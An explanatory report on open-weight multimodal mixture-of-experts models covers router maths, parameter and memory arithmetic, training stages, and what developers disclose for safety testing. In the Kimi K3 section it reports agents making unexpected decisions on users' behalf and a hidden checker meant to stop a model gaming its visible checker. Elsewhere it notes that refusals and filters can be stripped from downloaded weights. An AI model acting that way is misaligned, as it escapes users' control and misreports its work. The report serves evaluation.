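# Open-weight multimodal mixture-of-experts models: how they are built, trained and released, and what this means for safety evaluation

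## How an open-weight multimodal mixture-of-experts model works

An open-weight multimodal mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that anyone can download, that takes images or other media as well as text, and that uses only a small part of itself on each piece of input. The download contains the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers set during training that determine what the model does. In a mixture-of-experts design, many layers hold several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and run only a few of them at a time. Examples include Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released in April 2025, and Kimi K3, a far larger Chinese model from July 2026.

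Some open-weight mixture-of-experts models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, take only text. gpt-oss-120b still appears often below because OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) breaks the model down in enough detail for readers to check the arithmetic.

### One token, one layer

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of numbers. In gpt-oss-120b, the table has 201,088 entries and each vector is 2,880 numbers long. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (36 in this model), and each layer adds its output to the vector.

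Almost all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. The attention block moves information between tokens. In "the river bank", for example, it adds information from "river" to the vector for "bank". The feed-forward block works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a large grid of weights, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by another grid to return it to the original length. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software running the model uses those scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

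In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token passes through all the weights of every feed-forward block, so adding weights to these blocks increases the computation for every token.

### Experts and the router

A mixture-of-experts layer keeps the transformer's attention block but replaces its single feed-forward network with many. The idea predates the transformer. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) traces it to 1991, when Jacobs and colleagues used a gating network to blend the outputs of several local experts. Every expert ran on every input, so adding experts increased computation proportionally. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues avoided this by running only the few experts with the highest gating scores.

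The component that does the scoring is the router, and it is tiny. *Sticky Routing* (2026) describes the standard form as a single matrix with one row per expert. For gpt-oss-120b that comes to 128 rows of 2,880 numbers, or about 370,000 weights, next to some 3.2 billion in the experts of the same layer. Multiplying the matrix by the token's vector *x* gives one score per expert. The layer keeps the *k* experts with the highest scores ("top-*k*" selection), turns their scores into mixing weights, runs those experts, and adds up the results:

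$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here *T* is the set of chosen experts, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert *i*, $g_i(x)$ is its mixing weight, and *y* is what the block adds to the token's vector. The mixing weights come from the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each of these powers by their total, so the results are positive and sum to 1.

Suppose a layer has four experts, the router gives them scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0 for some token, and *k* is 2. The layer runs only experts one and two on this token. Since $e^{2.0}$ is about 7.39 and $e^{1.0}$ about 2.72, their mixing weights are 7.39/10.11 and 2.72/10.11, or roughly 0.73 and 0.27.

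Published formulas differ in which experts the softmax covers. OpenAI and Li take it over only the selected experts, as in the example. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) gives a formula that takes it over all the experts and then drops those outside the top *k*. In the example, that would leave weights of 0.64 and 0.23, which don't sum to 1. Dividing each by their sum, as *Unifying Mixture of Experts and Multi-Head Latent Attention for Efficient Language Models* (2025) does, restores the weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

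The model selects experts separately for every token in every layer, so gpt-oss-120b selects 4 of 128 experts in each of its 36 layers to produce one token.

Many designs also include shared experts, which run on every token without routing and add a term to the formula. According to *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026), shared experts capture generally useful knowledge, which leaves the routed experts free for the rest. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ARIA*, describe an open multimodal model with 66 experts in each layer, of which 2 are shared and the router picks 6 of the other 64. Using many small experts like these is a design choice that gives the router more combinations to choose from. Picking 2 experts out of 16 allows 120 combinations. Splitting each expert into four and picking 8 out of 64 raises that to about 4.4 billion with the same amount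 of computation.

Without a correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert that happens to score well early on gets more tokens, improves more from training on them, and scores better still, while the others barely train. The usual remedy is an extra penalty during training. For *N* experts, the penalty is *N* times the sum of $f_i p_i$, where $f_i$ is the share of assignments that went to expert *i* and $p_i$ is the average probability the router gave it. With four experts and one choice per token, the penalty is 1 when the experts are used perfectly evenly and 4 when the router sends every token to the same expert with probability 1. Training lowers the penalty along with the prediction error, which evens out the load.

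Using experts evenly may not predict text best, so the two aims can conflict. *Expert Threshold Routing* describes a way to avoid this by adding a bias to each expert's score when selecting experts, but not when computing the mixing weights. If expert three in the example had received too few tokens, a bias of 1.0 would raise its score from 0.1 to 1.1, above expert two's. The layer would then run experts one and three, with mixing weights of 0.87 and 0.13 computed from their original scores.

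Lasy and colleagues studied two text models and found that each expert responds to a scattered collection of narrow features, rather than to a whole subject such as medicine or a language such as French. Multimodal models do show a coarser division, between images and text. In most layers of ARIA, Li and colleagues found some experts that image tokens activate more often than text tokens do, although the design did not reserve any experts for images.

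### Total and active parameters

Because of routing, a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights to process each token. The weights used for a single token are called active parameters, while total parameters are all the weights in the model. In a dense model, the two numbers are the same. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports that Scout has 109 billion total parameters and 17 billion active parameters.

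Li's rough rule for the active count is to add the fraction *k*/*N* of the routed experts to everything that always runs. OpenAI's breakdown of gpt-oss-120b provides a test. The expert blocks hold 114.71 billion weights, and 4/128 of that is 3.58 billion. Attention adds 0.96 billion and the final scoring table about 0.58 billion, for a total of 5.12 billion, compared with OpenAI's published figure of 5.13 billion. The rule can also be applied in reverse to Scout, which has 16 routed experts. If one of them runs per token, as in its sibling Maverick, the rule implies that the routed experts hold about 98 billion weights and everything else about 11 billion. Each token uses the 11 billion plus a sixteenth of the 98 billion.

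The amount of computation depends on the number of active parameters. A standard estimate of training compute is 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues count only active parameters in *N* for mixture-of-experts models. By this measure, Scout needs about as much arithmetic per token as a dense model of 17 billion parameters, and less than a sixth of what a dense model of 109 billion would need.

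*K2-Horizon* (2026) offers a fairly clean comparison of quality between dense and mixture-of-experts models, because the same project trained one of each at a similar size. The dense model has 32 billion parameters, while the mixture-of-experts model has 36 billion and activates about 4 billion of them for each token. The mixture-of-experts model does about a seventh of the computation per token and scores within a few points of the dense one on every benchmark the project reports.

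Memory is another matter. The next token may need any of the experts, so all of them have to sit in memory, ready for use. The size of the weights is the total parameter count times the bits per weight. Scout comes as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each:

109 billion × 2 bytes = 218 GB

Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by storing each weight with fewer bits, though this can make the model less accurate. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, Scout takes about 55 GB. The Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre processor when Scout came out, has 80 GB of memory, so the 4-bit version fits on one and the 16-bit version needs at least three. Hugging Face (2025), the platform where most developers post their weights, also mentions running 8-bit weights on a single server processor. Those weights take 109 GB, so the processor would need more memory than an 80 GB H100 has.

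The same arithmetic applied to some other models gives the following.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 17 billion | 16% | 218 GB | 55 GB |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | 4% | 800 GB | 200 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b (text only) | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4% | 234 GB | 58 GB |
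| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 4% | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB |

Scout and Maverick do the same amount of arithmetic per token, but Maverick needs almost four times as much memory. Actual files are slightly larger than the sizes in the last column. The gpt-oss-120b download is about 65 GB, because OpenAI stores the expert weights at 4.25 bits each and keeps other parts at higher precision. Long inputs need working memory in addition to the memory for the weights.

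Hardware requirements limit who can use an open-weight model in practice. The smaller gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-20b, runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have. Kimi K3's developer recommends running it on a cluster of 64 or more accelerators, so although anyone may download it, few could run it without renting hardware.

### How images get in

A transformer layer can process vectors that don't represent text, so a model can take in a picture once a vision encoder has turned it into vectors of the same length as the word vectors.

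ARIA first resizes the picture so that its longer side is 490 pixels, or 980 for more detail, and cuts it into small patches. A vision transformer, a network built like a language model but trained on images, produces a vector for each patch. A projection module then condenses these vectors into 128 visual tokens, or 256 for the larger size, using trained query vectors that each gather information from across the picture. The visual tokens join the text tokens in one sequence and go through the same layers, where the same routers assign them to experts. ARIA handles video as a series of frames. The visual encoder adds 438 million parameters, so ARIA activates 3.9 billion parameters for a visual token and 3.5 billion for a text token.

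A developer can combine vision and language at different points in training. The cheaper way is to train a connection between a finished language model and a finished vision encoder, sometimes without changing the language model's weights. In early fusion, the developer trains one shared network on image and text tokens together. Meta's *Llama 4 models* page contrasts the models' early-fusion design with "separate, frozen multimodal weights".

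Some researchers define early fusion more strictly. Shukor and colleagues use the term only for models with no separate vision encoder, where raw image patches go through one linear step and then straight into the transformer. Llama 4 doesn't meet that definition because Meta kept an encoder, based on an earlier model called MetaCLIP, and trained it separately alongside a frozen Llama model. This report uses early fusion in Meta's looser sense, which allows a separate encoder.

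Shukor and colleagues provide decent evidence on which approach works better. They trained 457 models to compare their strict form of early fusion with designs that put an encoder in front. When both kinds were trained from scratch, their error fell at nearly the same rate as compute increased. The models without an encoder did slightly better at small sizes, trained faster and used less memory. Adding a mixture of experts lowered the error further without increasing the compute needed to run the model, and it worked best when the router learned its own assignments instead of following a fixed rule that separated images from text. The largest of these models had about 4 billion active parameters, so the results may not carry over to a model the size of Kimi K3.

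When image-text pairs enter training also seems to matter. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) varied when the pairs were introduced while holding their overall share at 10 per cent. Visual understanding was strongest when they were included from the first update.

### Stages of training

Developers build these models in stages, and the names recur throughout the literature.

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most data. The model predicts the next token over trillions of tokens of text, or of text mixed with images if the model is multimodal. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Mid-training continues the same way on more specialised data. Meta used it to let Llama 4 handle longer text.

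Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, a scoring process rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. In direct preference optimization, it trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Meta post-trained Llama 4 with light supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then light direct preference optimization. Meta found that too much supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization left the model less room to explore during reinforcement learning and hurt its reasoning.

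Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger. In ordinary pre-training, a model is given only the token that actually came next. A teacher gives the student more information from each example by supplying a probability for every possible token, perhaps 40 per cent for "bank" and 15 per cent for "bed" after "the river". Meta distilled Maverick during pre-training from Behemoth, a model of nearly two trillion parameters that was unfinished and unreleased when Maverick came out.

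Refusals come mostly from post-training. At this stage OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to decline a wide range of harmful requests, having already filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the pre-training data. Post-training can use a very small share of a model's training data. For ARIA it used 20 billion of nearly 8 trillion tokens, about 0.25%, though the description of that stage gives its aim as better question-answering and instruction-following and doesn't mention refusals. Someone who wants to change how a finished model behaves does not have to repeat pre-training.

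### Open weights, open source and hosted access

Most developers of downloadable models publish the weights but not the training data or training code. People often call these models "open source", but open-source software comes with everything needed to rebuild it and a licence that places few limits on use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review that governments commissioned from independent experts, therefore calls them open-weight. It includes Meta's Llama models in this group because their training code is missing and their licence has restrictions. OpenAI also uses "open-weight" for gpt-oss, which has a permissive licence.

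The report ranks models by how much access outsiders have to them. The first level is models that nobody outside the company can use. Next are models that people can use only through an app, then those that outside software can query through an application programming interface (API), then those that customers can also fine-tune through the provider. Open-weight models come next, and the highest level is models whose weights, data and code are all public without restrictions on use.

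A model can be offered at several levels of access at once. Kimi K3 can be downloaded, but it is also available through its developer's own app and API. Customers who use the app or API are in much the same position as customers of a closed model, because only those who run a copy of the model have the freedoms that open weights provide.

One of those freedoms is being able to record every intermediate number the model computes, known as its activations, including the router's scores for each token. Customers of a hosted service see only the input and output text. Lasy and colleagues relied on this access when they matched routing decisions in gpt-oss-20b to internal features. It also helps attackers. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that some methods of getting round a model's refusals work only with direct access to the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that weaknesses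 found in an open model may carry over to similar closed ones.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also retrain it on any data and for any purpose, without anyone else knowing. Some closed providers sell fine-tuning too, but the training runs on the provider's machines and the altered weights stay there. The ARIA team released code for fine-tuning its model on as little as one graphics processor. People use this kind of access to adapt models to under-served languages or to legal and medical work, but others can use it to train a model to stop refusing requests.

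External filters are even easier to avoid. A hosted service may run separate checks on each request and answer before anything reaches the user. These checks run on the provider's servers and are not in the downloaded file, so a person running the weights on their own computer can leave them out.

A developer cannot recall a downloaded copy of a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a company can do with a model it hosts: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, cut off an account, update the safeguards and withdraw the model. The company loses all of these controls over a downloaded copy. Hugging Face can remove a model from its site, which makes it harder for casual users to get, but copies on private disks and other sites remain. A developer who finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Researchers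 benefit from this permanence because a saved file stays the same, while a hosted model may change or vanish between experiments.

### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

Model-level safeguards against misuse are part of the weights. One example is a trained tendency to refuse requests for help with a weapon. System-level safeguards operate outside the model and include filters on inputs or outputs, monitoring for suspicious patterns of use, and checks on who holds an account.

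Model-level safeguards are part of the downloaded weights, so every user starts with them but can alter them by changing the weights. System-level safeguards are not part of the weights, and OpenAI warns in the gpt-oss model card that developers may need to add their own protections to match those around its hosted products. Meta released some system-level safeguards alongside Llama 4, including Llama Guard, a separate model that checks requests and answers against a list of hazards, and Prompt Guard, which detects attempts to manipulate the model. A company building a customer service tool has good reason to install these, but someone who downloaded the model to misuse it does not.

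The distinction also affects how to interpret test results, because a refusal rate measured through a company's app reflects both the model and its filters. The filters may account for much of a high rate. Testing the downloaded weights by themselves on the same questions gives the model's own refusal rate.

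## What developers publish about architecture and training

Developers of open-weight models describe them in four main kinds of document. A launch post is an announcement on the company's website, written partly to win users. A model card is a summary page that accompanies the weights, usually with a table of specifications and benchmark scores. A technical report is a longer paper on how the developer designed and trained the model. A configuration file is a short list of settings, such as the number of layers and experts, that software reads to load the weights.

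The developer writes all four, but some of the content is much easier to check than the rest. The first person to download the model would notice if the configuration file gave the wrong number of layers, because the model would fail to load or would produce nonsense. Probably nobody outside the company would find out if the model card gave the wrong number of training tokens.

### What the downloaded files let anyone check

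Developers release weights as named grids of numbers, so anyone can count the numbers and read each grid's dimensions. This helps when sources disagree about a model's size, as they do for GLM-5.3, a text-only model that the Beijing company Z.ai announced in August 2026. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) gives 700 billion parameters. *GLM-5.3*, a page by LM Studio, which makes software for running models, gives 753 billion, of which 40 billion are active. Z.ai's headline figure for GLM-5, an earlier model in the same lineage, was 744 billion, also with 40 billion active.

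SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows AI hardware, cites a count of 753,329,940,480 parameters in the files of GLM-5.2, which has the same base model as GLM-5.3. The configuration it lists has 78 layers. The first 3 are dense, and the other 75 each have 256 routed experts and 1 shared expert. The model's vectors are 6,144 numbers long, and each expert has an inner width of 2,048. If each expert consists of three 6,144-by-2,048 matrices, as in most current designs, it holds 37.7 million weights. The routed experts alone then hold about 725 billion, so a total of 700 billion is too low.

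The totals of 753 and 744 billion parameters differ by about 9 billion, close to the 9.7 billion weights in the experts of a single layer. Some developers ship an extra layer that drafts several tokens ahead but leave it out of the model's stated size, which would explain the difference. The active parameter count also supports this explanation. Li's rule gives about 42 billion active parameters for a total of 744 billion and 51 billion for a total of 753 billion, and Z.ai's figure of 40 billion is closer to the first.

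The public Hugging Face record for *GLM-5.3* shows that the model runs 8 routed experts per token and stores most weights in an 8-bit format. Its component names include a score-correction term in the router, which looks like the load-balancing bias that *Expert Threshold Routing* describes.

None of this shows how the weights were trained. The files contain no record of the training data, the computing time, or the tests the developer ran before release, so outsiders have to rely on the developer's account of them.

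A tester with enough hardware can check a developer's benchmark scores by rerunning the benchmarks on the downloaded weights. In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026).

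Z.ai's broader claim that GLM-5.2 ranks roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 held up less well. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its own private software-engineering test. A developer can report public benchmark scores accurately and still overstate a model's ability, for instance if the training data included the benchmark questions or very similar ones.

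### Llama 4, a well-documented case

Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Maverick in April 2025. Much stronger open models have come out since, but these two are still worth studying because Meta published training figures that some developers of newer models leave out.

Meta alternated dense and mixture-of-experts layers in Maverick to lower the cost of running the model. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 128 routed experts and one shared expert. A token goes through the shared expert and one of the routed experts.

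The published sizes fit this description. By Li's rule, Maverick's routed experts hold about 386 billion weights, or 3.0 billion for each of the 128 experts, summed over all layers. Scout's hold about 98 billion, or 6.1 billion for each of its 16. Scout's figure per expert should be about twice Maverick's if the experts are the same size in both models and appear in every layer of Scout but every second layer of Maverick.

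Meta's claims about Scout's long inputs are harder to assess from the files. Meta trained Scout on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens but advertised a limit of 10 million, about 40 times as long. To support these longer inputs, some attention layers don't encode token positions, and the software adjusts the attention scores as the input grows. Readers can confirm this design from the code and settings, but not whether Scout makes good use of 10 million tokens. As evidence that it does, Meta offered retrieval tests and measurements of prediction error on very long stretches of code.

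#### Data and compute

Meta reports training Scout on about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on about 22 trillion, with a data cutoff of August 2024. Another figure in circulation, "more than 30 trillion", comes from a passage in the launch post about Behemoth, the larger model used as a teacher.

The training data came from public sources, licensed material and Meta's own products. The product data includes public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's conversations with Meta AI, the company's assistant. The text covered 200 languages, more than 100 of them with over a billion tokens each. These descriptions don't include the amount of data from each source, and nobody can work it out from the weights.

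Meta also reported computing time: 5.0 million hours on H100 processors for Scout and 2.38 million for Maverick. Outsiders can't verify either the hours or the token counts, but they can ask whether the two are compatible. The 6*ND* estimate for Scout is

6 × 17 billion × 40 trillion ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations

Dividing that by 5.0 million processor-hours gives about 227 trillion operations per second on each processor. The same calculation for Maverick gives 262 trillion. Meta says it reached 390 trillion per processor when training Behemoth, so both results are plausible. This check would catch a gross error, such as a misplaced decimal point, but not a consistent set of made-up numbers.

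Meta therefore used nearly twice as much computation to train Scout, the smaller model, as it used to train Maverick. Maverick still scores higher on most of Meta's benchmarks, for example 69.8 against 57.2 on GPQA Diamond. Maverick has far more experts, and Meta also distilled it from Behemoth, so the comparison doesn't show which difference helped more.

#### Distillation and post-training

Behemoth has 16 experts and 288 billion active parameters. Maverick's pre-training loss used both the actual next token and Behemoth's probabilities as targets, and Meta changed their relative weight as training went on. For most of the data, Meta distilled Behemoth into Maverick while Behemoth was itself in pre-training, which spread out the computation needed to run Behemoth.

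Meta reported 7.38 million processor-hours for training Scout and Maverick combined, which excludes the compute used to train Maverick's teacher model, Behemoth. Because Meta did not release Behemoth, evaluators could not repeat the distillation or test whether odd behaviour in Maverick came from its teacher.

Meta was more specific about how it chose examples for post-training. It used earlier Llama models to rate the difficulty of the examples for supervised fine-tuning, then removed more than half as too easy. For Behemoth it removed 95 per cent. During reinforcement learning, it alternated between training the model and using the updated model to filter the prompts, keeping those of medium or high difficulty. Meta credits this with a large improvement, but the launch post doesn't include the examples, so other developers can adopt the general approach but can't reproduce it exactly.

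On safety, the launch post mostly lists methods. Meta filtered pre-training data, added safety examples in post-training, and had automated attackers hold multi-turn conversations with the model in a procedure called Generative Offensive Agent Testing. The post gives no success rate for those attacks. Its only refusal figures are for debated political and social topics, where Llama 4 declined fewer than 2 per cent of questions, down from 7 per cent for Llama 3.3. These figures measure excessive refusal and don't show how the model handles a request for help with a weapon.

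In its launch post, Meta advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. Meta attributed the rating to an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, which was not the version people could download.

### The Kimi K3 family

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights about ten days later. K3 builds on several earlier models. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a text model with 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) explains how Moonshot then extended K2 to images. Moonshot trained K2.5 on text and images jointly, and argues that this improved its performance on both. The usual approach was to add images late in training and in large proportions.

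Some of K3's design is older still and appears in Kimi-VL, a much smaller image model. According to *Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026), Kimi-VL has 64 routed experts per layer, 6 of which are chosen for each token, along with 2 shared experts and a balancing bias in the router. K3 keeps this pattern with 896 routed experts, 16 of which run for each token, and 2 shared experts.

#### Smaller experts through a narrower vector

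K3 has 896 routed experts, which would normally make the model enormous. K3 limits its size by having them work on a shortened vector. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), an engineering study of how to run the model faster, describes the steps. A token's vector has 7,168 numbers. The router uses the full vector to score all 896 experts and picks the top 16, with a balancing bias that affects only the selection. A separate matrix compresses the vector to 3,584 numbers, which the 16 chosen experts process. The layer then combines their outputs and expands the result back to 7,168 numbers. The two shared experts use the full 7,168-number vector.

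Each routed expert has three grids of 3,584 by 3,072. Kimi's model card lists 93 layers, one of them dense, so the routed experts hold

3 × 3,584 × 3,072 × 896 × 92 ≈ 2.72 trillion weights

out of a stated total of 2.8 trillion. At full width the same experts would hold about 5.4 trillion. The active count also works out. Sixteen experts in each of 92 layers come to 48.6 billion weights, and the shared experts, routers and compression grids add another 17.5 billion. That leaves about 38 billion of the stated 104 billion for attention and everything else, which is reasonable for a model this wide. These figures, then, don't depend on trusting Moonshot.

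Keeping the load even across 896 experts is difficult. The common method moves each expert's bias up or down by a fixed step, which adapts slowly if the step is small and makes the load swing if it is large. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, a summary of Moonshot's technical report, describes the replacement, quantile balancing. The training software measures how close each token came to choosing a given expert, then sets that expert's bias to the value that would give it exactly an equal share of tokens. In an example with eight tokens and four experts, loads of 4, 3, 1 and 0 become 2 each.

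#### Attention and vision

K3 also changes how tokens exchange information. Standard attention, or full attention, compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the computation. Most of K3's layers instead use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it with each token. This takes less computation but loses detail, so K3 also includes some layers of full attention. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports, based on the released configuration file, that 69 layers use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use full attention, with full attention in every fourth layer and in the last.

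Another component, Attention Residuals, lets a layer draw directly on the outputs of much earlier layers. K3 groups its layers into blocks to save memory. Neurohive's summary of the technical report describes eight blocks of 12 layers, which would total 96, but *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes seven blocks of 12 and a final block of 9, which matches the model's 93 layers.

Moonshot trained K3's 401-million-parameter vision encoder from scratch, using ordinary next-token prediction. Developers usually start from an encoder already trained to match images with captions. According to Neurohive, an encoder of that kind caused repeated instability when Moonshot trained it together with the language model, and the one trained from scratch did equally well on vision benchmarks. The released weights contain only the finished encoder, so this comparison depends on Moonshot's own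 training curves.

Moonshot claims that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient to train as K2, meaning that K3's design reaches the same prediction error with about 40% of the computation. To test this, an outsider would have to train a series of models with both designs on the same data.

#### How Moonshot post-trained K3

According to Neurohive, K3's post-training had three stages. Moonshot first fine-tuned the model on worked examples that earlier Kimi models had produced and that were then checked. Many of these were long records of an AI agent completing a task. Next, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to make nine specialist models, one for each combination of three areas (general tasks, general agents and coding agents) and three levels of reasoning effort. A specialist that exceeded its token budget received a reward of −1.

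The last stage distilled the nine specialists into one model, the student. The student generates an answer, and the relevant specialist computes its own probability for each token. The reward for each token is the logarithm of the ratio of the specialist's probability to the student's, cut off at a limit. If the specialist's probability for a token is 0.6 and the student's is 0.3, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely.

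In some agent tasks, Moonshot gave K3 only a goal, some constraints and a way to check its work. The reward depended on the final state of the computer, because an agent may report success when it has failed. Moonshot also kept a second, hidden checker with different test cases, to discourage the model from satisfying the visible checker without doing the task.

This emphasis had a side effect, which Kimi's launch post lists as "excessive proactiveness" among the model's limitations. When instructions are ambiguous or something small goes wrong, K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. Moonshot attributes this to training on long, difficult tasks and advises users to write stricter instructions. The warning is useful to anyone planning to give K3 access to real systems, but the post does not include a measure of how often the behaviour occurs.

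### Current models compared

The table below compares K3 with other recent releases, and includes Llama 4 Maverick as a reference point. The details for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 come from NVIDIA's *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B* (2026), and those for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 come from Featherless' *MiMo-V2.5* (2026). NVIDIA and Featherless host other companies' models, and their pages condense the developers' own model cards. Where the table has a dash, the developer may therefore have published the figure elsewhere.

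| Model | Total / active parameters | Experts per layer | Inputs | Training tokens | Post-training | Developer's safety-related results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion / 17 billion | 128 routed (1 runs), 1 shared | Text, images | About 22 trillion | Light fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, preference optimization | Refusals on political topics |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | 896 routed (16 run), 2 shared | Text, images, video | — | Fine-tuning, nine specialists trained by reinforcement learning, distillation | Hacking ability |
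| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion / about 104 billion | Same base as K3 | Text, images | — | K3 plus much more reinforcement learning | Hacking ability |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion / 17 billion | 512 (10 run), 1 shared | Text, images, video | "Trillions" | Reinforcement learning in many simulated environments | Security of the code it writes |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 310 billion / 15 billion | — | Text, images, video, audio | — | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on agent tasks, distillation from several teachers | — |
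| GLM-5.3 (text only) | 753 billion / 40 billion | 256 routed (8 run), 1 shared | Text | — | More reinforcement learning on GLM-5.2's base | Hacking ability |
| gpt-oss-120b (text only) | 117 billion / 5.1 billion | 128 routed (4 run) | Text | "Trillions" | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | Refusals, jailbreaks, biology and hacking ability |

Other releases extend the range of sizes. Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B has roughly 26 billion total parameters and 4 billion active, as its name indicates. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which accepts only text, has 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 doesn't accept images, so a safety result for it can't cover them. Z.ai also makes a multimodal relative of GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion total and 18 billion active parameters, according to NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash*.

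The columns on size and experts are the most reliable part of the table. For example, Qwen3.5's published dimensions multiply out to 387 billion weights in its routed experts, which leaves a plausible 10 billion for the rest of the model. The entries in the last column are harder to compare between models. Four of them include hacking ability, which is a measure of capability. Only Llama 4 and gpt-oss have an entry for how often the model declines requests, and Llama 4's covers only political and social topics.

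### New skills from an existing base

The developers of Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 released them under new names without repeating pre-training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3 and credits its gains to reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas. On the company's own test of long coding tasks, the score rose from 55.95 to 61.2 per cent.

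Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, the company reported 46.2 for GLM-5.2 and, about two months later, 66.9 for GLM-5.3.

Hacking ability seems to have risen as well. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. CAISI measured 21.4 per cent for GLM-5.2, and eWeek reports that Z.ai measured 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3. CAISI used its own version of the test, so the set-up may explain some of the difference. Even so, CAISI's July result was probably a very inaccurate description of "the GLM-5 series" by the end of August.

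*Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for security work, gives more controlled evidence because it compares models that share a starting point. It tests them on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the goal is to find a hidden string. Extra training on coding sometimes made a model clearly better at the puzzles and sometimes much worse, depending on whether the training data taught the kind of reasoning the puzzles require. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model that is better at coding is also better at hacking.

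The same project fine-tuned a Qwen model with 125 billion parameters on examples of exploit writing. Before fine-tuning, the model had at most reproduced a flaw, without gaining any control over the program. The fine-tuned version, built on the same pre-trained base, gained limited control in only two cases, both involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, and neither was a complete attack.

A safety result for an earlier model therefore doesn't carry over to a post-trained successor. Extra reinforcement learning may add dangerous skills or weaken refusals, but a developer may also use post-training to make a model safer, and only a new test can show which effect is larger. Moonshot, for example, cut hacking data before it released K3.1 Pro's weights, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

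Configuration files are the easiest published documents to check, but they don't show what a model has learned to do. SemiAnalysis uses GLM-5.2's configuration file as its source for GLM-5.3's architecture because the two models share a base. A model can learn to write exploits while its layers, experts and parameter totals all stay the same. A careful evaluator therefore records the exact version of the files tested, which Hugging Face identifies with a unique code. Users have needed this precision with Meta's Llama 4, for example, which came in base, instruction-tuned and 8-bit forms.

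Delays in releasing weights can also be a problem. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its app and API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their arrival on 5 November, so people used the model for about two weeks before anyone outside the company could download and inspect it. During the wait, Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that "open-weight" was still only an intention, and that the announcement was a launch post with no technical report.

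### What developers leave out

The safety tests a company discloses can change from one release to the next. The card for *GLM-5* reported a test on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks about software flaws. For GLM-5.2, CAISI found that Z.ai had reported no results on cyber capability, on agent security (whether hidden instructions in an email or document can take over a model that is carrying out a task) or on safeguards. Z.ai published cyber scores again for GLM-5.3. The company evidently could run such tests, so for GLM-5.2 it probably chose either not to run them or not to publish the results.

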